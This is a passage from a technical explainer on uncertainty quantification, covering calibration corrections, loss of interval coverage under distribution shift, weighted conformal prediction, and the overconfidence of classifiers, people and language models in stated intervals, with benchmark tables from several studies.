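A second experiment used ensembles to predict the forces on atoms in acrolein, a small molecule with two main shapes. The force sigmas were much too large, and the single scale factor of 0.208 reduced them to about a fifth of their original size. Before correction, only three molecular geometries met the researchers' threshold for low uncertainty. Afterwards, 4,518 did with the single factor and 4,546 with isotonic regression, so the single factor provided almost all of the benefit.

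The correction reduced the number of new training geometries needed. Without it, the researchers added 10,045 uncertain geometries to the training set, but the correction let them leave out the 4,546 that the model already predicted well. The model trained on the remaining 5,499 was about as accurate on a separate test region, with a typical force error of 1.20 compared with 1.26 for the larger set.

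### Does a corrected model know more?

Garain and colleagues point out that correction changed neither the predictions nor the networks' ranking of cases by uncertainty. It used the calibration data only to set the scale of the uncertainties. If knowing its own uncertainty means that a model assigns higher uncertainty to harder cases, the correction did not improve this.

The earlier example, where the standard deviation is 1 for easy cases and 3 for hard ones, shows the two contributions separately. Suppose three models make the same predictions but output different sigmas, and conformal prediction corrects each model's intervals using plenty of calibration data.

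| Stated sigmas, easy and hard | Corrected half-widths, easy and hard | Overall coverage | Coverage, hard cases | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 2.00 and 6.00 | 95.45% | 95.45% | 4.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 5.07 and 5.07 | 95.45% | 90.9% | 5.07 |
| 3 and 1 | 15.2 and 5.07 | 95.45% | 90.9% | 10.1 |

After correction, all three models pass the two-sigma test and have the same overall coverage, but they still differ in how well their interval widths match their errors. The model in the top row gives wider intervals to the cases it predicts less accurately, so only the scale needed correcting. The model in the middle row doesn't distinguish these cases from the ones it predicts well, and the model in the bottom row gives them narrower intervals.

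Real corrections leave similar gaps. According to *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023), the 13,885 molecular predictions that Pernot tested had already undergone isotonic regression with a calibration set of 10,000 molecules. Many sigmas for light molecules were still too large, as an earlier section described. A correction that uses only the stated uncertainty can't distinguish light molecules from heavy ones with the same sigma.

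One could reasonably object to saying that the knowledge came "from outside", because everything a model learns about its errors comes from data, and a calibration set is more data. A thermometer that reads 2 °C too low is useful once its owner knows to add 2 °C, and few people would care whether the adjustment happens inside the instrument. Together, the model and its correction give a more accurate estimate of uncertainty than the model alone.

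The distinction between the two also becomes less clear as corrections become more flexible. A scale factor that varies with the input, or a separate conformal correction for each group of patients, can learn which kinds of case are hard. Such a correction is itself a model of the original model's errors, and it needs enough data to learn them.

Conformal prediction would give about 95% coverage even to a model with random sigmas, so good coverage after correction is evidence that the calibration data resemble the test data, but almost no evidence about the model. The earlier comparison with a constant sigma is more informative, as long as the tester corrects both versions on the same calibration set. If some cases are clearly harder than others and the model's own sigmas still don't give narrower intervals than the constant sigma at equal coverage, the model has contributed only the predictions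 at the centres of its intervals.

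## What happens to coverage on unfamiliar inputs?

The corrections in the previous section work because the calibration cases resemble the new ones. On inputs unlike any in the training data, coverage can fall from 95% to almost zero, with or without a correction. Such inputs are the hardest test of a model's uncertainty estimates, because the training data don't determine how wide the intervals should be there.

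Suppose a model learns how concrete strengthens over its first 28 days, and a builder uses it to predict the strength at one year. The strength might level off at 40 megapascals or keep rising to 55, and both curves could fit the first 28 days equally well. A prediction of 40 with a sigma of 2 would be excellent if the strength levelled off at 40, but 7.5 sigmas too low if it reached 55.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, state formally that even unlimited training data don't determine the distribution of outcomes outside the range of the training inputs unless we add assumptions. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, likewise conclude that any statistical guarantee in a region without data needs further assumptions. The earlier linear regression could have the right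 coverage at every input, however distant, only because the true relationship was linear everywhere.

The impossibility proof for conditional coverage relied on a region so small that training data would rarely fall in it. When a model extrapolates, every new case may lie in such a region.

### Four methods on one curve

Haußmann and colleagues give a simple demonstration with one input and one outcome. They trained four methods on data from a limited interval and tested them inside and outside it. The methods were a Gaussian process, a network with conformal prediction, a variational Bayesian network and a repulsive ensemble.

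Inside the training interval, all four methods followed the true curve about equally well, had similar uncertainty bands and came close to nominal coverage. Outside it, their bands were visibly different. When the test included points from outside, all four calibration curves moved clearly away from the diagonal, and the pull distributions became broader and distorted. A tester with data only from inside the interval would have had no reason to prefer one method to another.

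The example uses one curve and one configuration of each method, and the results appear only as graphs. The test pools points from inside and outside the training range, so the size of the deviation depends on the proportion of each. If half of the points lay outside the range and coverage inside it was 95%, a pooled figure of 75% would mean that coverage outside was only 55%. The researchers add that a Gaussian process with a carefully chosen kernel can do better when the extrapolation is mild.

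### Seven engineering datasets

In a much larger test, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets, using 95% intervals, which correspond to about two sigma. The training sets were small, with at least 154 and at most 3,000 rows, and so were the neural networks, which had two hidden layers of 32 to 128 units.

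The researchers tested each method under three degrees of shift. For no shift, they split the same data randomly into training and test cases. For a mild shift, they skewed the test cases towards one end of a physical variable, such as temperature. On most datasets, the chance of a case going into the training pool was 18% if it was one standard deviation above the average and 82% if it was one below. For a severe shift, they trained on one set of conditions and tested on another.

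| Dataset | Training conditions | Severe-shift test | Growth in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | up to 28 days old | over 28 days old | 3.6-fold |
| Heating needs of buildings | glazing up to 25% | glazing of 40% | 5.6-fold |
| Output of a power plant | coolest 75% of hours | hottest 25% | 1.4-fold |
| Drag on a yacht's hull | lower speeds | higher speeds | 70-fold |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14-fold |
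| Remaining life of jet engines | one type of fault | a new type as well | 1.4-fold |
| Carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor | before December 2004 | the following winter | 2-fold |

The first five tests require extrapolation. In the last two, the inputs overlap with the training data, but the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. The last column compares errors under the severe shift with those without a shift, using the median across the 11 methods that always give a finite interval.

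The next table gives average coverage over the seven datasets. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The "worst group" is the part of the test data with the lowest coverage, such as the oldest concrete. Widths are percentages of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
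|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Boosted trees, mean and sigma | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Boosted trees, quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Random forest, quantiles | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
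| Neural network, quantiles | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal, boosted-tree quantiles | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |

The last row counts only cases where the method gave a finite interval, which were a small minority under the severe shift.

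With no shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. The mild shift lowered average coverage by a few points on most datasets, but coverage in the worst group was usually another 5 to 10 points below the average. For concrete, yachts and turbines, the groups were ranges of the shifted variable, so the gap shows that coverage fell with distance from the bulk of the training data.

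Under the severe shift, the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval each had average coverage between 40% and 75%. Their coverage averaged 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. Coverage tended to fall more where prediction errors grew more (rank correlation 0.74). Larger errors lower coverage unless the intervals also widen. For example, if errors are normally distributed and grow 3.6-fold while the intervals stay the same width, coverage falls from 95% to 41%.

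Three tree-based methods had the smallest errors under the severe shift but covered only 40% to 55% of outcomes, because their intervals hardly widened.

The benchmark is too small to rank the methods. A test for consistent differences in their Winkler scores found none (p = 0.63), but with seven datasets it could easily miss a real difference. Three of the datasets come from simulators and a fourth from towing-tank experiments. Each dataset shifts one variable at one cut-off, and another cut-off could give different averages. The five random seeds vary the split and the initial weights, but not the environment. Lawal and colleagues didn't include large models and tested only 95% intervals, so the results don't show coverage at one or three sigma.

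### Trees repeat their outermost values

A decision tree sorts cases by thresholds, such as whether glazing exceeds 20%. Every input beyond the last threshold gets the same prediction and interval.

On the building data, a random forest and a conformal boosted-tree model both predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%, but the actual average was 25.4. The tree-based methods' intervals covered between 2% and 4% of outcomes on these data and none on the yacht data, where drag rises steeply with speed. Conformal correction couldn't help because the amount of widening was based on cases where the predictions were roughly right.

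The same limit appears in *TabularMath* (2026), which tested models on tables of numbers generated from school arithmetic problems. Tree ensembles can't predict a value above the largest in their training data, and they correctly answered at most 0.2% of the questions from outside the training range.

### Gaussian processes cover by being wide

Far from its training data, a Gaussian process goes back to its starting assumptions. Its prediction returns to the overall average, and its sigma rises to a ceiling, which was 3.6 °C in the earlier temperature example.

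Among the methods that always gave finite intervals, the two Gaussian-process methods had the highest average coverage under the severe shift, and also the widest intervals. On the turbine data, a Gaussian process with the benchmark's default kernel covered every test case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes, which is too wide to be useful. Even with wide intervals, the conformal Gaussian process covered only 32% of test cases on the yacht data.

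*SPARC* (2026), a study of materials discovery, has another example of coverage without accuracy. For catalysts with cobalt levels held out of training, its adjusted 90% intervals contained all 56 outcomes, but the predictions at the centres of those intervals had squared errors nearly nine times as large as those from predicting the average of the 56 outcomes every time.

How quickly a Gaussian process's intervals widen depends on the kernel, and the training data are a poor guide to which kernel will work outside their range. Lawal and colleagues chose kernels by their Winkler scores on held-out cases from the training conditions. Under the severe shift, this raised coverage on one dataset and lowered it on another, compared with the default kernel.

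| Dataset and method | Default kernel | Kernel chosen on training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine, Gaussian process | 100% | 80% |
| Turbine, conformal Gaussian process | 100% | 54% |
| Buildings, Gaussian process | 8% | 48% |
| Buildings, conformal Gaussian process | 25% | 72% |

Other methods had the same problem with their settings. Improvement on held-out data from the training conditions had a rank correlation with improvement on the test set of 0.33 under no shift and 0.40 under the mild shift, but only 0.04 under the severe shift. Under the severe shift, tuned models beat the default settings 49% of the time.

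### Ensembles rank their errors well but widen too little

The predictions of networks like those in the benchmark continue in straight lines beyond the training data. If the members of an ensemble continue in different directions, their disagreement widens the interval, but that disagreement can be smaller than their error.

Under the severe shift, the deep ensemble's interval widths had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with its errors. This is high, given that exactly correct sigmas reached only 0.55 in the simulation by Rasmussen and colleagues described earlier. The ensemble tended to give wider intervals to the cases it predicted worst, but its intervals were too narrow overall and covered only 60% of the true values. The correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods and about zero for the constant-width method.

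*Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026), a study of models that predict forces between atoms, also notes that an uncertainty estimate can rank errors better than other estimates do and still be too narrow where the model extrapolates.

The ensemble's failure looks easier to repair than the trees', because a single scale factor might correct it. Lawal and colleagues didn't test whether a factor fitted on familiar data would be large enough. Their results for conformal methods, which rely on similar calibration data, aren't encouraging.

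### Weighted conformal prediction

A *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same, is easier to correct. For example, a summer may have more hot days than before, while outcomes on hot days keep the same distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapted conformal prediction to this case. According to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), this method has become the standard tool for it.

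Each input x gets a weight w(x), the number of times more common it is under the new conditions than in the calibration set. Calibration case i then counts for a share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ)/(Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

where the sum runs over the calibration cases and x is the new input. The new case has the remaining share, w(x)/(Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)). Its score is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The interval extends to the smallest score q at which the shares of all scores up to q add up to at least 95%. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

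Suppose a calibration set has 90 mild days and 10 hot ones, and half of the new days will be hot. Each hot day then gets a weight of 5 and each mild day 0.56, because hot days are 5 times as common as before and mild days 0.56 times as common. The calibration weights add up to 100, so a new hot day has 5/105, or 4.8%, of the total weight. The calibration scores hold the other 95.2%, which is just enough for a 95% interval, but the interval must extend to the largest score. If 60% of the new days were hot, a new hot day would have 6/106, or 5.7%, of the weight. No finite interval could then reach 95%, so the method would return an infinite one, which Lawal and colleagues call abstaining.

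Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is

(Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²,

which gives 36 for the 100 days above when half of the new days are hot.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by wing sections. Ordinary 90% conformal intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Exact weights restored coverage to 90.8%. In practice the weights are unknown, but a classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones can estimate them without any new outcomes. Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%.

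The method needs overlap between the training inputs and the new ones. If an input never occurred under the training conditions, its true weight is infinite, and only an infinite interval has guaranteed coverage.

### When is abstaining the right answer?

Lawal and colleagues applied weighted conformal prediction to intervals from boosted-tree quantiles. Under the severe shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% across the five extrapolation datasets.

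| Dataset | Mild shift: abstained | Mild shift: coverage of the rest | Severe shift: abstained | Severe shift: coverage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Buildings | 54% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Power plant | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 76% | 90% | 100% | none answered |
| Turbine | 0% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Jet engines | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
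| Air sensor | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

Abstaining was reasonable on the extrapolation datasets because the calibration data contained no information about errors in the new region. An engineer who receives no interval can take a measurement, add a safety margin or ask a colleague, but a narrow interval with 2% coverage gives no warning that anything is wrong. The Gaussian process whose intervals were twice as wide as the range of outcomes was in effect abstaining too, although its output did not indicate this explicitly.

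A method's coverage means little without the share of cases it answered, because a method that always abstained would never miss but would be useless. Under the mild shift, where a useful interval was possible in principle, the method still abstained on 76% of the yacht cases. The effective calibration set there was equivalent to only seven cases. On the six datasets where the researchers knew the exact weights, using them led to slightly more abstention than using estimates (28% compared with 26%), so poor estimates of the weights weren't the cause.

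Under the severe shift on the concrete data, the method gave finite intervals to only about eight cases per run, and 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. That percentage is imprecise because it is based on so few cases. The guarantee didn't apply to these cases anyway, because all of them were older than any concrete in the training data.

The jet engines and the air sensor are more worrying, even though coverage of the answered cases was close to 95%. In winter, at most 1.6% of the sensor's readings fell outside the training range on any one input, but cold weather and ageing had changed what those readings meant. Weights based on inputs can't correct such a change, and no check of the inputs alone can reliably detect it. In one run that scored every winter hour, the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% of outcomes in each month from December to March, down from at least 93%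 on held-out hours before December.

### New engines and new sources of data

The way the data is split can also introduce a shift. The jet-engine dataset has many rows per engine, one for each operating cycle. Lawal and colleagues normally kept all of an engine's rows together when they set aside calibration data. In a separate experiment without any deliberate shift, they drew calibration rows at random, so the same engine could supply both training and calibration rows. They then measured coverage on new engines.

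| Conformal method | Whole engines | Random rows | Worst group, whole engines | Worst group, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Boosted-tree quantiles | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% |

Calibrating on random rows made the intervals 11% to 30% narrower. A model predicts an engine it has trained on more accurately than a new one, so the calibration errors were too small. The conformal guarantee failed because the calibration rows and the new engines were not exchangeable. The groups in the last two columns are bands of remaining life, and low coverage in one band could affect decisions about when to service an engine.

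In *SteelAgent*, Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses of coverage for the tensile strength of steel. They examined 90% conformal intervals and varied what the test cases shared with the training data.

| Test cases | Coverage | Average width, megapascals |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| New grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 |
| New families of steel | 76.1% | 385 |
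| New sources of data | 37.6% | 412 |

The intervals were only 9% wider for new sources than for random records, although a similar model's typical error was 2.4 times as large. The four tests differ in group size as well as novelty, and the family test leaves out some records.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always reduce coverage. Volkov and colleagues give the example of a model whose error is exactly one unit at every input. An interval extending one unit on each side will contain the true value for any new input. Coverage falls only if the errors become larger than the intervals allow, which can't be known from the inputs alone.

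### Where can the missing information come from?

Lawal and colleagues conclude that a guarantee outside the training range must come from another source, such as physical knowledge or new measurements. Pfister and Bühlmann derive intervals by assuming that a curve's slope outside the training range stays within the limits seen inside it. If the curve reaches 20 at the edge of the data and its slope throughout the training range lies between 1 and 3, then four units further on it must lie between 24 and 32. Applying such bounds to the upper and lower quantiles gives prediction intervals that widen with distance from the data. The assumption would probably fail for the yacht, whose drag rises much more steeply at high speed.

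*Engression* (2023) relies on a different assumption, that noise is added to the input before the curve turns it into an outcome. If training inputs go up to 2 and the noise can add up to 2 more, some training outcomes reflect the curve at 4. In simulations where this assumption held, networks fitted to 20 random datasets agreed closely on the median up to an input of about 4 and then began to diverge. On three real datasets, the method's 95% intervals kept good coverage outside the training range, while those from linear regression and two quantile methods did not. Three datasets are little evidence that the assumption holds in general.

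Using new measurements requires fewer assumptions. Under the conformal rule in the previous section, 21 labelled cases from the new conditions are enough to build a finite two-sigma interval with guaranteed average coverage, if later cases come from the same conditions.

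## How does this compare with overconfidence in classifiers and language models?

Tests for overconfidence in classifiers, people and language models resemble the coverage test. Each compares a stated probability with how often the statement turns out to be true. If a classifier gives rain a probability of 90% on many days, it should rain on about 90% of them. In the two-sigma coverage test, every statement is that a value will fall inside a given interval, and the stated probability is always 95.45%.

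### Expected calibration error

A classifier's confidence usually varies from case to case, so testers sort its predictions into bins of similar confidence. The standard summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, defines as

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Bin b holds n_b of the N predictions, acc(b) is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins.

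| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 60 | 90% | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| Lower confidence | 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points. Over all 100 predictions, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 71%. That gap is only 7 points because underconfidence in the second bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the first.

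The ECE is the classifier's counterpart of the ENCE and has the same weaknesses. A classifier that gives every case a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, and a small test set makes a well-calibrated classifier look worse calibrated than it is.

Much of the concern about overconfident classifiers goes back to a 2017 paper by Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger. They found that deeper and wider image classifiers tended to be more overconfident than the small networks of the 1990s. One network with 110 layers had an ECE of about 16.5 points on a dataset with 100 kinds of object. A one-number correction called *temperature scaling* reduced this to about 1.3 points. For two classes, it replaces a confidence c with

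ĉ = σ(logit(c)/T),

where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), the function σ (here not a standard deviation) converts the result back to a probability, and T is the temperature. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. The correction works much like multiplying every predictive sigma by one factor.

Later work weakened the link between size and overconfidence. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested newer image classifiers and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions, the local filters in most earlier networks. The 2017 result therefore applies to a particular generation of networks and doesn't show that large models in general are overconfident.

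### People's intervals

In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran a coverage test on people, mostly business students at Harvard. The participants gave quantiles for ten unknown quantities, such as the number of eggs that US farms produced in a year. The ranges between their 1% and 99% quantiles should have missed 2% of the true values, but missed about 40%. The ranges between their 25% and 75% quantiles contained about a third of the true values instead of half.

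If the errors were normal and centred, the 50% ranges were about 60% of the correct width and the 98% ranges about 35%. Asking another group for 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles hardly helped, since those ranges also missed about 40% of the true values. In a further experiment, participants received feedback on one set of questions before answering a second. Their miss rate at the 98% level fell from 34% to 19%, still far above the intended 2%.

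### Language models asked for intervals

Language models can write intervals too. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built FermiEval, a test made of estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten, and the test set has 500 questions. They asked three small commercial models for 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% intervals. The models were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024, and a 2025 Grok model that the paper calls Grok-3-mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another.

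The 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average, and coverage hardly changed with the requested level. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. If the model's only error had been a sigma of the wrong size, coverage would have risen from 63% at the 90% level to about 84% at 99%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a language model bases its interval on only part of its distribution of possible answers. If that part holds a share β of the probability, an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α contains β(1 − α) of the full distribution. With β at 0.65, and if the full distribution is correct, coverage would be about 59%, 62% and 64% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. These figures are close to GPT-4o-mini's, but coverage would also barely change between levels if a model gave much the same interval whatever level the prompt requested.

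Larger models did somewhat better on forecasts. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The eleven models date from mid-2025 to early 2026 and could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90% interval. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, but only 68.2% when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level.

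Coverage fell from about 86% on questions where the models stopped after one round of searching to 65% on those that took five. The questions that took more searching were probably harder, and the models did not widen their intervals enough for them. Most models also covered less than 65% of the answers above 100,000. This comparison is less reliable because it groups questions by the true answer, which can make coverage look uneven even for a well-calibrated forecaster.

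For all eleven models, intervals tended to be wider where errors were larger. Qin and Andriushchenko see this as evidence that the models adjust to difficulty. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, so a small true value makes both ratios large. This would produce some correlation even if the widths contained no information about difficulty.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much lower coverage. They asked eleven models, mostly from the second half of 2025, to estimate 400 population statistics, such as smoking rates and salaries, with 95% intervals. Coverage was between 9% and 44%. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6% of the true values, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 contained 9.5%. Opus was also far more accurate, with a median error of about 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for Haiku.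 The larger model's better coverage may therefore be due more to better estimates than to better judgement of their uncertainty.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the shortfall. One question asks for a "95% confidence interval" for the percentage of people from Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. A model could interpret this as a request for the sampling error of a survey. If 20% of 500 respondents scored that high, the sampling interval would extend only 3.5 points on each side, however uncertain the model's own estimate of the percentage was. This is the confusion between confidence intervals and prediction intervals described in the first section.

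The table gives some of these results as the ratio used earlier, which compares an interval's width with the width it would need if errors were normal and centred. Those assumptions are doubtful for such varied questions, so the ratios are rough.

| Test | Model | Nominal coverage | Empirical coverage | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% | 0.55 |
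| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% | 0.36 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% | 0.76 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | DeepSeek V3.2 | 90% | 61.5% | 0.53 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 42.6% | 0.29 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the uncorrected linear regression with 20 parameters and 100 training points had a ratio of 0.82. Conformal correction brought coverage close to nominal in both FermiEval and the study by Hobor and colleagues.

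Evidence on whether more reasoning improves coverage is mixed. Hobor and colleagues ran nine of their models at up to three levels of reasoning effort and found no significant overall effect on coverage (p = 0.25), although intervals became wider. In a version of QuantSightBench that supplied background information but no search tool, coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained only two to three points, and GPT-5.1 had no consistent gain. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so only the Opus gain is clearly larger than would be expected by chance. Reasoning may help more when the prompt contains information to work through than when the model has to recall a statistic, but neither study tested this.

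### Newer models and richer tasks

A language model that can analyse data has a better basis for an interval. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models simulated datasets and asked them to estimate effects, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 from the second half of 2026, could write and run code, so they could calculate intervals with ordinary statistical methods.

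The language models' 95% intervals contained the true effect too rarely, on both a realistic exam and a harder one. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the true effect but the interval was too narrow to include it. On the harder exam, GPT-6 Astra was best on questions with a right or wrong answer, but came fourth overall because its intervals were weaker than its estimates.

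Some effects could not be determined from the data, so the correct response was to decline to answer. On the realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra decided correctly whether to abstain in 96% of the cases where abstention was at issue. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 48%, even though it got 98% of the other questions marked right or wrong correct. A model can therefore be good at answering questions but poor at recognising which ones are unanswerable.

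Some recent models have given wide enough intervals. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tested ten models on 30 and 31 October 2026. Each model forecast, with 80% intervals, how changes such as adding an AI voice agent would affect simulated bank call centres. The leading forecasters' intervals covered 80% to 100% of the simulated effects, so they were about right or too wide. The intervals of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often covered only 11% to 50%.

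All the models overstated some effects. For example, they predicted that a voice agent would increase repeat calls by about five times as much as it did in the simulation. Coverage in the simulation had a rank correlation of 0.78 with coverage on 33 real organisational changes, which suggests that the differences between models are not specific to the simulator. However, Siddiqui works for the company behind the benchmark, and outsiders can't easily check the results because the simulator and scoring code are private.

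These tests show that language models' intervals are often, but not always, overconfident, and that a model's coverage on one task poorly predicts its coverage on another. The tests differ too much in their tasks and nominal levels to show a trend over time.

### Why a written interval differs from a learned sigma

When a network learns to predict sigma, the training loss penalizes any mismatch between that sigma and the network's errors on the training data. A language model learns mainly by predicting text. Later training may reward correct answers, but that alone doesn't compare the intervals the model writes with outcomes over many cases. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest training models on this comparison, with a version of the Winkler score as the reward.

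The interval a language model writes can also differ from the one implied by its own probabilities. For GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues built a second set of intervals from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible power of ten. They selected powers from the most probable down until their total probability passed the nominal level, then took the range from the lowest selected power to the highest.

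| Nominal coverage | Written intervals | Intervals from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The second set was still overconfident, but much less so. Its Winkler score was better at 95% and 99% but worse at 90%, where the extra width outweighed the reduction in penalties for missed values. At least part of the overconfidence therefore arises when the model turns its distribution of answers into a written interval.

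A language model's coverage also depends on how the question is worded. Specifying the 90% level raised GPT-5.4's coverage by 7 points. A regression model's sigma doesn't depend on wording, and it sets the intervals at every level, so the three-sigma interval is always three times as wide as the one-sigma interval. A language model can write each interval separately, so its 99% interval may not be wider than its 90% interval by the right amount.

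We can infer little about a small regression model from a language model's 60% coverage. More data or the textbook corrections would largely fix the linear regression's narrow intervals, but neither applies directly to an interval that a language model writes about silver supplies. The language model's test questions also cover unrelated subjects, while a regression model usually predicts repeated cases of one kind. "Small" also means something different for language models, since the smallest one in Shen's study has about 500 million parameters and the sand networks described earlier had at most about 140,000.

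### Stated confidence in small language models

Shen's study tested whether small language models can indicate when a person should check a model's answer. The study used eleven models from 2024 and early 2025, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence as a whole number up to 100. One set of questions covered school science. The other was TruthfulQA, in which common misconceptions suggest wrong answers.

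The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets. On the science questions, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters was right 25.5% of the time and had an ECE of 69 points. The version with 12 billion parameters was right 89.2% of the time and had an ECE of 7 points. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were more accurate, since stated confidence hardly changed with size.

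Gemma 3 12B's confidence was almost useless for finding its errors. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 50.9% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the models exceeded 66% on this measure. A model whose confidence is always close to its overall accuracy resembles a regression model with a constant sigma of the right size.

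Temperature scaling failed on the weakest models because dividing the logit by a positive number can lower a confidence towards 50% but never below it. If a model's confidence is always above 50% but its accuracy is below 50%, its ECE can't fall below the difference between 50% and its accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its minimum ECE was 27.6 points, and temperature scaling left it at 28.3. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant to the logit, which lets confidence fall below 50%, and it reduced the ECE to 6 points.

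Neither correction changes how the model's answers rank by confidence, so neither makes errors easier to find. Shen therefore looked for a confidence threshold above which a model could answer alone. For each threshold, the method counts the errors above it on 200 calibration questions and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, using a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound adjusted for trying several thresholds.

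With a maximum error rate of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had an acceptable threshold. Qwen2.5 14B could answer 99.8% of the science questions and 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions, and Qwen2.5 7B could answer 93.3% of the science questions. With a maximum of 10%, no combination had an acceptable threshold, partly because the calibration set was small. Qwen2.5 14B's error rate on the science test was about 8%, but 16 errors in 200 questions give an upper limit of about 12% on the error rate, even without the adjustment.

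Confidence before a task shows a similar pattern. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three 2026 models to estimate, from the task description alone, how likely they were to complete tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a server. Two of the models have about 9 billion parameters, and the third, GLM-5.2, is much larger. The table gives results for a set of 100 tasks, with the average prediction calculated by adding the gap between predicted and actual success to the actual success rate.

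| Model | Actual success | Average prediction | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | about 86% | 13 points | 0.21 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | about 77% | 22 points | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | about 80% | 38 points | 0.40 |

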